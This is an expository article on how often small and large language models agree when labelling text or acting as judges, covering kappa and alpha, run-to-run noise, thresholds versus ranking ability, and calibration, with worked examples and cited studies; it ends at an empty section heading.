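# Agreement between small and large language models on classification tasks, and the reliability of models as judges

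## Labels, judges and how agreement is measured

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. These models are often used to classify text, for example to mark a comment as abusive or a news story as good or bad for a share price. Developers usually offer a model in several sizes, and the small ones cost much less to run than the large ones. Anyone with a million items to label will therefore want to know how often the small model would give the same label as the large one, and on which items the two would differ. Agreement also matters when one language model, called a judge, grades the output of another. A grade is a label too, and a judge that shares the mistakes of the model it grades will mark those mistakes as correct.

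Suppose a small model and a large model each mark 1,000 website posts as harmful or not harmful. Human moderators have also labelled the posts, and their labels, called reference labels, count as correct. The small model matches the reference labels on 800 posts and the large model on 900. The two models match each other on 860, so their raw agreement, the share of items to which two labellers give the same label, is 86%. Whether 86% is high depends on the two models' accuracies, on how many posts they mark as harmful, and on how often each model would match itself if run again.

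### How a language model comes to give a label

Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a moderation model, with versions of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, that sorts users' prompts and models' responses into safe, controversial and unsafe. One variant receives instructions containing the task, the safety policy, the conversation and the answer format, and writes the label as text. The other has a classification head, an extra output layer that gives a label after every token (a word or piece of a word), so that a system can stop a harmful response before it is finished.

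On English prompts, the three sizes of the writing variant average 88.1, 89.3 and 90.0 on F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of flagged items that are truly unsafe with the share of unsafe items that the model flags. For each test, the averages count "controversial" as either safe or unsafe, whichever gives the better score. On one test, that choice alone changes the largest model's score by 14 points, so a model's decision threshold, or where it draws the line between safe and unsafe, can matter more than its size. The averages also don't show whether the three sizes miss the same posts.

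With a general-purpose model, the labelling rules go into the prompt. Zhao (2026), in *Annotation Agreement in the LLM Era*, a lecture at Brandeis University, demonstrates three ways to get the label, using five short sentences for or against a policy. The user can ask for the label alone, ask for the label and a confidence score from 0 to 1, or restrict the answer to a single letter and read the probability the model assigned to each letter. The third method uses letters because a word like "Support" may break into two tokens, and the probabilities for the first token would then be incomplete. The model wrongly labelled one sarcastic sentence, "Great—another 2% fee, exactly what we needed," as Support, with a stated confidence of 0.85. The token probabilities were nearly equal, at 0.47 for Support and 0.41 for Oppose.

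Calibration is how closely a model's probabilities match how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the posts it labels with 80% confidence. Calibration is separate from accuracy, since a model that is right on 60% of posts and reports 60% confidence on each is perfectly calibrated. Checking calibration requires the model's probabilities, which are often unavailable. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* but had to leave out calibration because most of the vendors do not expose token probabilities.

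Some written answers contain no valid label. Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Decision Support with LLMs*, asked 14 models whether each of 1,350 financial news articles was positive or negative for a company's shares. About 2.4% of the replies fitted neither label, because the model had written "neutral" or "unsure" or something the software could not read. The rate was 6.1% for Llama 3.2 3B and zero for Gemma 3 27B. A study can drop such replies or count them as disagreements. Dropping them makes the models that produce the most of them look better, so the choice affects how models compare.

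### What counts as small

A model's size usually means its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Developers publish this number for most models whose weights anyone can download, but rarely for closed models, so researchers use price as a substitute. For example, Megahed and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at $15 per million output tokens, with Claude 3.5 Haiku, at $4.

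Price is a rough guide to model size. Within one vendor's range, the more expensive model is probably the larger one, but across vendors the order can reverse. In the April 2026 price list that Norman and colleagues give, GPT-oss 120B costs $0.15 per million input tokens and Qwen 3 8B costs $0.20, although the GPT-oss model has fifteen times as many parameters. Studies also use size labels inconsistently. The "larger" Llama model in the financial news study has 3 billion parameters, which other researchers would call small, and *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025) classes models of 50 to 80 billion parameters as "medium".

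### Judging as classification

A judge may mark an answer as right or wrong, which is a two-way label like harmful or not harmful. It may instead give a score, say from 1 to 5. These labels have an order, so a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Or it may read two answers to the same question and pick the better one, with the labels "first", "second" and sometimes "tie". This verdict can change when the tester swaps the order of the two answers, so careful testers run both orders.

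A judge's choice between two answers can be checked against either a preference or a fact. Norman and colleagues had their judges compare pairs of answers from MT-Bench, where the reference is the preference of human experts, and from JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively right. With either reference, agreement between two judges that grade the same answers is calculated the same way as agreement between the two moderation models.

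### Who is right when the models differ

Here is the full count for the 1,000 posts.

| | Small model right | Small model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Large model right** | 780 | 120 | 900 |
| **Large model wrong** | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| **Total** | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The accuracies fix the totals but only partly determine the four inner cells. The large model is right on 100 more posts than the small one, so the posts that only the large model gets right outnumber those that only the small model gets right by 100. With two labels, the models disagree on a post exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so the number of disputed posts is 100 plus twice the number that only the small model gets right. The small model can be the only one right on between 0 and 100 posts, because the large model makes only 100 mistakes. The accuracies alone therefore put disagreement between 10%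 and 30%, and raw agreement between 70% and 90%.

Within that range, agreement would be 74% if the models' errors were independent, meaning that a mistake by one made a mistake by the other no more or less likely. Both would be right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of posts and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%.

The observed 86% agreement determines the rest of the table. The models disagree on 140 posts, and the large model is right on 100 more of these than the small model, so the large model alone is right on 120 and the small model alone on 20. Both models are wrong on the remaining 80 of the large model's 100 mistakes. In general, if D is the share of items on which the models disagree and g is the gap in accuracy, the better model alone is right on (D + g)/2 of the items and the weaker one alone on (D − g)/2.

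Because the models share those 80 mistakes, a label they agree on is only slightly more reliable than the large model's label alone. In the table, they agree on 860 posts and are wrong on 80 of them, an error rate of 9.3%, compared with 10% for the large model on its own. Agreement would be a much better reason to trust a label if the models' errors were independent, because they would then agree on 740 posts and be wrong on only 20 of them, an error rate of 2.7%.

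All of this requires knowing the models' accuracies, which have to be measured against reference labels. Without those labels, 86% agreement shows only that the two models' accuracies differ by at most 14 percentage points, so both models could be excellent or poor.

With more than two labels, two models can both be wrong about an item and still disagree. One might label a spam post as harassment and the other as hate speech. Agreement is then the share of items that both get right plus the share that both get wrong in the same way. For accuracies of 80% and 90%, agreement must still fall between 70% and 90%, but an observed agreement of 86% no longer determines how many posts both models get wrong. That share could be anywhere from 8% to 10% of posts, and at 78% agreement it could be anywhere from 4% to 8%. For this reason, researchers who work with multiple-choice questions also measure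 how often two models give the same wrong answer among the items both get wrong (error agreement), or use Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which measures how similar two models' answers are beyond what their accuracies imply.

### Cohen's kappa and rare labels

Two models that each mark a random 5% of posts as harmful will agree on 90.5% of posts. Both will mark a post harmless 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time, and both will mark it harmful 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. If two models each mark 5% of posts as harmful, 90% agreement between them is therefore no better than chance.

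Cohen's kappa is the usual correction. With Po for the observed agreement and Pe for the agreement that two labellers with the same label frequencies would reach by chance,

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance (Pe). If two models agree on 90% of posts and each marks half the posts as harmful, Pe is 0.5 and kappa is 0.4/0.5 = 0.80. If they still agree on 90% but each marks 5% as harmful, Pe is 0.905 and kappa is −0.005/0.095, or about −0.05.

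Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters, to items that some raters skipped and to ordered labels. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected from the overall label distribution, and it is interpreted much like kappa. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and used alpha to measure their own agreement as human coders. They agreed on whether a text dealt with fiscal policy for 88% of texts, with an alpha of 0.73. They agreed on whether a text raised commercial issues, which was a rare label, for 90% of texts, but alpha was 0.37. In all four studies with fewer than 14% positive labels, raw agreement was above 85% and alpha was below 0.45.

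Researchers disagree about how to interpret a low kappa when raw agreement is high. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this pattern in 1990, and many papers since have treated it as a flaw in the coefficient, the "kappa paradox". *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of coding agents, does so when a judge's kappa against human labels is just below zero for two rare kinds of violation, saying that a few disagreements on rare positives "mechanically deflate" the figure. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning, gives the same explanation for a weighted kappa (a version that gives credit for near misses) of −0.11 between ratings of the form of summaries, even though 78.6% of items matched exactly and no ratings differed by more than one point. By contrast, *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) treats low kappa as evidence of disagreement. Three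 models marked nearly every answer as negative in one category, so raw agreement was high, but the paper concludes from the low kappa that the models did not agree on which answers deserved the positive label.

The worked case of 5% supports the second reading. Each model marks 50 posts out of 1,000, and they differ on 100, so they never mark the same post. A site that removes harmful posts would remove a completely different set depending on which model it used, and a kappa near zero describes this better than "90% agreement" does. If both models had marked 25 of the same posts, raw agreement would have risen only to 95%, and kappa to 0.47.

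The complaint still has some merit when samples are small. If two models each mark five posts in a sample of 100, every additional post that both mark adds 0.21 to kappa. A kappa that can change that much with one post is not worth quoting to two decimals. Nakamura and colleagues make the same point about their own samples of 100.

Rare positives can also lower kappa by making the raters' positive labels less reliable. Zhao gives a table in which raw agreement stays at 82% while kappa falls from 0.64, with half the items positive, to 0.07, with 1% positive. The figures are for two raters who err independently and are each right on 90% of positive items and 90% of negative items. When only 10 posts in 1,000 are harmful, each rater flags about 108, of which 9 are harmful and 99 are false alarms, and the two raters' false alarms mostly fall on different posts. The raters are as accurate as before,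 but kappa is lower because their positive labels are now nearly worthless.

Other coefficients avoid the drop but can be high even when two models share no positives. Megahed and colleagues report two of them alongside alpha: the Brennan–Prediger coefficient, which assumes that chance spreads labels evenly, and Gwet's AC1, which is designed to address the paradox. For the two models that never flag the same post, Brennan–Prediger is 0.80 and AC1 is 0.89. Norman and colleagues ask anyone validating a judge to put a chance-corrected figure ahead of the raw agreement rate. This is sensible, but for a rare label, the counts of shared and unshared positives are more useful than any single coefficient.

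### The noise floor

A small model that labels the same 1,000 posts twice will often produce two different sets of labels. This self-disagreement is the noise floor, and the gap between a small and a large model means little until the noise floor has been measured.

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects which one is picked. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, yet the output often still varies between runs. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models of that time ten times each at temperature 0. On a two-option task, judging whether a set of directions leads back to the start, all ten answers matched on 85% to 99.6% of items, depending on the model. On college mathematics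 questions with four options, GPT-4o gave the same answer all ten times on half the questions, and Mixtral 8x7B did so on 7%. When the team ran Llama 3 8B on its own hardware without any speed optimisations, the output did repeat, which suggests that the variation comes from the shortcuts hosting companies use to serve many customers at once.

Borderline items should be the most likely to change label between runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) tracked token probabilities across repeated runs and found that they varied negligibly near 0 or 1 but significantly between 0.2 and 0.8. The probabilities for Zhao's sarcastic sentence, 0.47 and 0.41, are near the middle of that range.

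Studies disagree on whether small models are less consistent across repeated runs than large ones. Pinhanez and colleagues found that they clearly are. At temperature 0.3, on four-option general knowledge questions, three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters gave the same answer in at least nine runs out of ten on 53%, 74% and 79% of questions, compared with 96% to 99% for three larger models. Megahed and colleagues used an easier two-way task at temperature 0 and found hardly any difference between most vendors' cheaper and more expensive models. Most of their models gave identical labels in all five runs on 88% to 98% of articles, and GPT-4o mini (93.9%) was slightly more consistent than GPT-4o (92.3%). The exception was DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, at 76%. Nakamura and colleagues found that, at temperature 1, GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once in ten runs on 11% of the texts that human coders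 agreed about and 41% of those they disagreed about. Qwen2.5-7B, a third of the size, changed its label on about 2% of the texts in each group. Task difficulty and the particular model seem to matter at least as much as the parameter count.

Judges vary just as widely in how consistently they repeat their own verdicts. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three judges three times each on MT-Bench and found that each judge's agreement with itself had an alpha between 0.27 and 0.56. The most consistent, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of items. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical scores in three runs at temperature 0 on 94% of items. There is therefore no standard allowance for this inconsistency, and each study has to measure it for its own judge.

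Overall accuracy can hide inconsistent answers. Llama 3 8B, the least consistent of those three small models in the test by Pinhanez and colleagues, had no stable answer on 47% of the questions. Yet its accuracy varied across the ten runs with a standard deviation of only 0.4 points, because changes from right to wrong cancelled changes from wrong to right. Consistent answers can also be wrong. Mixtral 8x7B repeated its answer on 99% of questions and was consistently wrong on 29%.

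Rewording the prompt also changes labels, and Zhao advises treating each version of a prompt as a different annotator. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) reports substantial disagreement between prompts with the same meaning for two models, with agreement rates varying by over 40%.

The results of Nakamura and colleagues allow a direct comparison between changing the prompt and changing the model. They ran seven open models with 64 versions of each prompt, made by including or omitting parts of it, and measured the chance that two randomly picked versions give different labels. On texts that the human coders agreed about, in the seven studies with the more reliable human coding, this chance ranged from 0.04 for Qwen2.5-14B to 0.19 for Mistral 7B. The same measure across 13 different models with one fixed prompt was 0.075. On texts that the coders disagreed about, it was 0.14 to 0.18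 across prompts and 0.25 across models. Some of the 64 versions leave out the definition or the classification rules, which is a more severe change than rewording. Even so, a good part of the apparent difference between models is no larger than what one model can produce when its prompt changes.

With repeated runs of a fixed prompt, the disagreement between two models can be compared exactly with each model's disagreement with itself. Suppose the small model labels a post "harmful" with probability p and the large model does so with probability q. Two independent runs of the small model differ with probability 2p(1 − p), two runs of the large model differ with probability 2q(1 − q), and a run of the small model differs from a run of the large one with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two probabilities from the third leaves (p − q)². Averaged over all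 posts, the disagreement between the models minus their average disagreement with themselves is therefore the mean squared difference between their probabilities of choosing "harmful", which is zero only if those probabilities match on every post.

If the small moderation model differs from its own second run on 6% of posts and the large one on 4%, then 5 points of the 14% on which they differ from each other are noise and 9 are a difference between the models. The large model's lead of 100 posts would hold up in a second run, since reruns barely change overall accuracy. But the 20 posts that only the small model gets right are just 2% of the total, less than either model's disagreement with itself, so a second run might well turn up a different 20.

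## Ability and calibration as sources of disagreement

In the moderation example, noise between runs accounts for 5 of the 14 points of disagreement between the small and large models. The other 9 could come from a difference in ability or in calibration. The small model may be unable to tell certain posts apart, giving a sarcastic threat and a harmless joke the same score while the large model scores the threat higher. Or both models may rank the posts in the same order from mild to harmful but assign them different probabilities or use different thresholds for flagging. The cause matters because a developer can adjust a threshold using a few dozen labelled examples, whereas fixing a lack of ability usually requires more training or another model.

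### One ranking, two thresholds

Suppose two models rank 1,000 posts in the same order, and one flags the top 150 while the other flags the top 250. They disagree on the 100 posts ranked 151 to 250. Lowering the stricter model's threshold until it also flags 250 posts removes all of the disagreement.

Suppose instead that each model flags 200 posts and only 150 of these are the same. The models again disagree on 100 posts, but moving one threshold can't remove all of the disagreement. Lowering one model's threshold might make it flag the 50 posts that only the other model flagged, but it would still flag 50 posts that the other does not. Raw agreement is 90% and Cohen's kappa is 0.69 in both cases, so neither figure shows whether the models differ only in strictness or pick out different posts.

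Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, does separate them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas. With H for the share of harmful posts that a model flags, F for the share of harmless posts that it flags, and z for the function that turns a share into a position on the normal curve,

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

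Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the model's typical scores for harmful and harmless posts, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those two typical scores. It is positive when the threshold is above the midpoint, which makes the model less likely to flag a post.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 posts are harmful. A model that flags 84% of the harmful posts and 16% of the harmless ones has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. A second model, with a higher threshold for flagging, flags 69% and 7%. Its d′ is also about 2, but its c is about 0.5. The first model labels 840 posts correctly and the second 882. This four-point gap in accuracy comes entirely from the difference in threshold, though it looks like a difference in ability.

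The formulas assume that scores for harmful and harmless posts are equally spread out. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found unequal spreads in every model it tested, and when spreads are unequal, moving the threshold also changes d′. The AUC (area under the curve) is a safer measure of ability because it does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen harmful post above a randomly chosen harmless one, and it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

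Two models can also differ in how much confidence they report. The usual correction is temperature scaling, which became standard after Guo and colleagues applied it to image classifiers in 2017. A developer fits one number, T, on labelled examples and divides the model's raw scores by it before converting them to probabilities. With T = 2, a probability of 0.90 for "harmful" becomes 0.75. *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the division keeps the scores in the same order, so the most likely label stays the same. Overconfidence of this kind therefore creates no disagreement when each model gives its most likely label, but it does when a site applies the same cut-off to both, such as removing every post with a "harmful" probability above 0.8.

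### Separating flag rates from items

The posts on which two models disagree are those that only the small model flags and those that only the large model flags. If these make up shares a and b of all posts, the models disagree on a + b, and their flag rates differ by |a − b|. It follows that

disagreement = difference in flag rates + 2 × the smaller of a and b.

The earlier arithmetic linking disagreement to the accuracy gap also works for flag rates. If the small moderation model alone flags 110 of the 140 disputed posts and the large one alone flags 30, then 8 of the 14 points of disagreement come from unequal flag rates and 6 from flagging different posts. Two runs of the same model flag about the same number of posts, so noise between runs adds to the part that comes from flagging different posts. The 5 points of noise in the example could account for most of those 6.

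Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, uses this split and warns that it does not identify the causes of disagreement. For example, suppose the large model flags 200 posts and the small model flags all of them except 60 sarcastic insults, which it scores as harmless. All of the disagreement then counts as a difference in flag rates, even though the cause is the small model's lack of ability. If a developer lowers the small model's threshold until it also flags 200 posts, it will add the 60 posts it ranks next. If none of those are the sarcastic insults, disagreement doubles from 60 posts to 120.

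Separating the explanations therefore takes more than the two flag rates.

| Test | What it needs | If only the thresholds differ | If the rankings differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the posts that each model alone flags | Both models' labels | One count is near zero, apart from noise | Usually neither count is near zero |
| Have each model flag the same number of posts, starting from its highest score | Both models' scores | Disagreement disappears | Disagreement remains |
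| Compare AUCs | Scores and reference labels | The AUCs are equal | The AUCs may differ |
| Refit each threshold on some labelled posts and compare the models on the rest | Scores and reference labels | Most disagreement disappears | Disagreement remains |

Two models with equal AUCs can still rank posts differently, since each could misplace different posts. The equal-number test detects this without reference labels, but it needs a score for each post, which a developer can't get from a model that returns only a label.

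### Evidence on thresholds

Lin had 11 open models of 1 to 21 billion parameters rate 189 interviews for signs of depression. Each model ran with 80 combinations of wording, answer format, scoring rule and transcript, giving 880 "raters". The reference label was the participant's own score on an eight-item questionnaire, where 10 or more counts as a positive screen. Among the 540 raters with an AUC of at least 0.70, two picked at random disagreed on about 40% of participants. Differences in how many participants the raters flagged accounted for 38 percentage points of this disagreement, and differences in which participants they flagged accounted for 2.3. Lin read the answer probabilities directly instead of sampling answers, so almost none of the disagreement comes from random variation between runs.

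Two models of the same size can have similar AUCs but very different thresholds. In their typical configurations, Qwen2.5 7B had an AUC of 0.81 and Mistral 7B had an AUC of 0.80. Among 100 people like those in the study, of whom 30 screen positive, Qwen would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one.

Thresholds explain less of the disagreement than these figures suggest. When each rater had to pick as many people as had actually screened positive, two raters still disagreed about 18% of participants. Most of this disagreement did not show up in the 2.3 points, because when one rater flags nearly everyone, there is hardly anyone left whom only a stricter rater could flag. Refitting the thresholds gave a similar result. With 40 labelled participants, average accuracy on the others rose from 61% to 75% and disagreement fell from 40% to 20%. Using 80 labels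 did not reduce disagreement further.

So for this mixed group of raters, about half of the disagreement came from thresholds and half from rankings. Rankings matter more when only the model changes. With the same prompt, switching models changed a median of 35% of decisions at the fixed threshold and 25% when both models flagged equal numbers. Lin also found that larger models ranked participants better, with a correlation of 0.82 between size and AUC, but were no better calibrated. Moving to a larger model changed 21% to 25% of decisions within the Qwen2.5 family, and 73% between Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. Lin's models answered without reasoning first, and newer, larger ones may behave differently.

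Thresholds can also shift for trivial reasons. When Lin reversed the answer letters so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of people flagged changed by a median of 21 percentage points and by as much as 85.

Moderation is closer to the running example. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had language models rate social media comments on ten questions, from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide. They analysed the ratings with a Rasch model, a statistical method from educational testing. In this model, the log-odds of choosing an answer over the next less hateful one equal the hatefulness of the comment minus the difficulty of the question, the severity of the rater, and a term for the step on the answer scale. A more severe rater therefore needs a more hateful comment before giving a high rating.

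Pooled ratings from nine models ranked comments in much the same order as human ratings did, with a correlation of 0.92. Their thresholds differed, though, and all nine flagged comments more readily than the median human. Across 33 models, those with higher scores on a general capability index flagged less readily, with a correlation of 0.52. A weaker model will therefore tend to flag more comments than a stronger one, even where both rank comments alike. But capability accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in how readily models flag comments, and the data don't show whether the trend comes from better judgement, from reasoning or from changes in how developers train models.

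A single correction for each model would not remove all of these differences. In 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, the model's severity on that question differed significantly from its overall severity. Severity also varied with the target of the comment. For comments about Black people, the less capable models all had lower thresholds than usual, while most of the more capable ones had higher thresholds. If a developer refits one overall threshold for a small model, some disagreements about particular groups will remain, and the developer could easily mistake them for a lack of ability.

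Unequal strictness also helps explain the low agreement in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, where three evaluator models with identical prompts had an average kappa of 0.118. Llama gave the positive label to nearly every answer in two of three categories, while Olmo and Qwen were generally stricter. Kappa reflects differences in both strictness and ranking, so the average alone does not show how much the models disagreed about which answers were worst.

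On scales with more than two grades, each boundary between grades has its own threshold. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, asked models who usually does various jobs and household tasks in four countries. GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, then sorted 11,660 free-text answers into five grades from "almost always men" to "almost always women". To check the grades, the team repeated the sorting with two open models and a simple program that searches for set phrases.

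| Classifier | Same direction as GPT-4o mini | Exactly the same grade |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.8% | 74.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 97.2% | 67.5% |
| Phrase-matching program | 98.7% | 57.9% |

"Same direction" means that both classifiers chose men, both chose women or both chose "equally". Between 88% and 97% of the disputes were only about degree, and they clustered at the boundary between "most often" and "almost always". The phrase-matching program graded only the 73% of answers that contained a set phrase, which probably helped it agree on direction. The pattern is consistent with the classifiers using different thresholds, but confirming this would require checking that one of them consistently gave the more extreme grade. The main disputes over direction came from answers in Hausa and Yoruba, where Qwen 3 32B matched GPT-4o mini on only 87.1%, and may reflect a weaker grasp of those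 languages.

### Evidence on ability

*Predicting on the Edge* (Narayan, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest early evidence that size helps on particular items. The researchers trained four sizes of Google's T5 model, from 60 million to 3 billion parameters, on tasks such as spotting toxic comments and sorting questions by topic. They then grouped the test items by how uncertain the smallest model was. No larger model did better on the large share of items where the smallest model was most certain, and the gains were concentrated where it was least certain. On the topic task, larger models did better only on groups of items where the smallest model's accuracy was below about 75%.

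Most of the smallest model's errors that the largest model corrected were on uncertain items, while the errors both models made were spread across all levels of certainty. So when a small model is confidently wrong, a larger one is often wrong too. Narayan and colleagues trained every model on labels for the task, which probably aligned the models' thresholds and left ability as the main difference between them. Models that work from a prompt alone have not had their thresholds adjusted in this way.

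Uncertainty predicted well where the larger model would help, but the rate of disagreement among retrained copies of the small model predicted this better. On the toxicity task, copies of the smallest model disagreed on 0.4% of the items in the most certain fifth and 21% in the least certain fifth. The small model's labels are therefore least stable on the items where a larger model is most likely to help.

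Training several copies of a model takes a lot of compute, so Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, made copies by quantization instead. Quantization stores a model's parameters with fewer bits each, which saves memory and slightly changes the model. The researchers gave 8,398 multiple-choice questions to an 8-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B and to lower-precision copies, and tested whether disagreement between the copies predicted the 8-bit copy's errors better than its own confidence did.

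The best disagreement score, from a 6-bit copy, separated wrong answers from right ones about as well as the copy's own uncertainty, measured by how evenly it spread its probability over the options. The AUCs were 0.684 for disagreement and 0.682 for uncertainty on the smaller model, and 0.766 and 0.767 on the larger one, Qwen3-1.7B. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.83, so disagreement mostly repeated the information in the model's confidence. Changing the order of the options and asking the same copy again worked better, with an AUC of 0.732 on the smaller model and 0.809 on the larger.

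The 6-bit copy of the smaller model gave a different answer from the 8-bit copy on 15.8% of questions, although their accuracies were almost equal at 49.8% and 49.5%. Models of equal overall ability can thus disagree this often because small changes flip answers that were nearly tied. The lowest-precision copies were close to guessing, and their answers differed most often from the 8-bit copy's where the 8-bit copy was most confident. Since all the copies came from the same training, this study can't show whether disagreement with a separately trained model would reveal more errors.

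Two models can flag items at similarly low rates but rank them very differently. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked four commercial models whether short German chat messages came from people or from AI. With every prompt, each model recognised at most 16% of the AI messages, so all four appeared to share a strong bias towards "human". But when messages were ranked by the models' confidence ratings, GPT-5.4 had an AUC of 0.53 to 0.73 across prompts, while its cheaper version, GPT-5.4-mini, had an AUC of 0.20 to 0.34. An AUC below 0.5 means that the smaller model tended to rate human messages as more AI-like than AI ones, which changing the threshold cannot correct.

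A model can rank items poorly even when it has the information to rank them well. In a larger experiment with six open models, Laubrock trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. These classifiers separated human from AI texts well, even though the models' own answers did not. Post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, made the answers worse on average, lowering d′ by 0.34. On a different task, judging whether negated statements were true, post-training corrected several models' answers. A small model's failure to tell items apart may therefore come from how it turns information into an answer, which further training can change without making the model larger. The effect of such training is hard to predict. Training on 2,000 correctly labelled news texts improved one model's judgements of newspaper and textbook passages but reversed its ranking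 of chat messages.

### How calibration changes with size and post-training

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) reported that larger language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in the right format. Later work found that post-training matters more than size. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and mathematics. They asked each question 50 times, grouped answers with the same meaning, and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models, which have had no post-training, were well calibrated at every size when they answered without reasoning first, and their calibration error did not correlate with their accuracy.

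The researchers attribute good calibration to training on text prediction, which penalises miscalibration. Suppose a model is 70% confident in its answers to a set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. Shifting some probability away from the answers it rates most likely would improve its predictions of the training text, so training should make that change if the model can easily learn it. To learn it, the model must be able to predict, before it starts to write, how likely it is to give each answer. It usually can't when it has to reason its way to a result, and the base models were badly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step.

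Post-training often optimizes for goals other than calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The base version and a version trained to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a version trained further on people's preferences between pairs of answers was significantly miscalibrated. But *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that instruction tuning, which also trains a model to imitate example answers, led to overconfidence in several model families. A small adjustment to the training targets reduced the overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy.

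Reward design has a similar effect. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), small models rewarded only for correct answers became the most overconfident. Small models trained with rewards based on the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between confidence and outcome, ended up well calibrated. Models of the same size can therefore differ widely in calibration because their developers used different rewards.

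In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the median confidence that models stated in words was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model and task, and it barely changed with model size. Larger models were better calibrated only because they were more accurate, which brought their accuracy closer to their stated confidence. A stated confidence of 0.9 may therefore be nearly right for a large model but far too high for a small one.

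Good calibration also does not guarantee that a model's confidence will distinguish its correct answers from its errors. Tao (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, found this across 80 models of 0.6 to 671 billion parameters. For example, a model that reports the same confidence for every answer is well calibrated if that confidence matches its accuracy, but its confidence can't be used to identify which answers are wrong. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that either stated confidence or token probabilities could look better calibrated for the same answers, depending on how the two were compared.

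Recalibration can remove much of the error, at least on the task used for fitting. Khan and T reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy in their 0.6-billion-parameter model from 18 points to 3. But a correction for one task may fail on another. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral*, the best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on school science questions, almost no correction, and 8.94 on questions designed to trigger common misconceptions. Lin had similar trouble applying corrections to 86 new interviews from the same laboratory. Subtracting each rater's average error, as measured on the earlier interviews, cut the median share flagged from 51% to 23%, although 34% of participants had screened positive. Thresholds set to match the earlier share of positives came closer, flagging 37%.

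### Ambiguous items and labels

Some disagreements persist because the item has no clear answer. Nakamura and colleagues compared language models with one human coder at a time and found that agreement dropped sharply on texts that divided the human coders. The models also disagreed more with each other on those texts. The researchers conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the texts or the coding rules, not from errors by particular models. If a post can be read as either a threat or a joke, a small and a large model may each give a defensible label.

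Unclear categories can also cause disagreement. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) had small models fill in 17 items from hospital discharge notes as "yes", "no" or "not documented". When different set-ups gave different answers, 98.1% of the disagreements were between "no" and "not documented". A note that never mentions smoking could reasonably get either label unless the instructions specify which to use. Here a clearer rule, or a single category for both, would help more than a larger model.

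The reference label may also be wrong. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) re-examined arguments about the minimum wage on which GPT-4o and o3-mini had differed from the human annotators. In a few cases, both the models and the annotators were wrong, and a third label was correct. Checking only disputed items misses mistakes that models and annotators share, so it can't give the full error rate of either.

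A model's confidence can't reliably identify ambiguous items, because it is also low when the model lacks the ability to answer. Narayan and colleagues suggest that this is why larger models improved most on the least certain items, even though every model did worst on them. A better check is to have several people independently label a sample of the disputed posts. If they agree, at least one of the models is probably wrong. If they split, neither a new threshold nor a larger model is likely to resolve the models' disagreement.

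## Comparisons that vary model size

A small and a large model usually differ in more than size. Their developers may have trained them in different years, on different text and with different rewards, and any of these differences can change the labels a model gives. To isolate the effect of size, researchers need to compare models that differ only in size. They also need to train each model several times, because changing only the random seed alters some of its labels.

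### Fifty copies of each size

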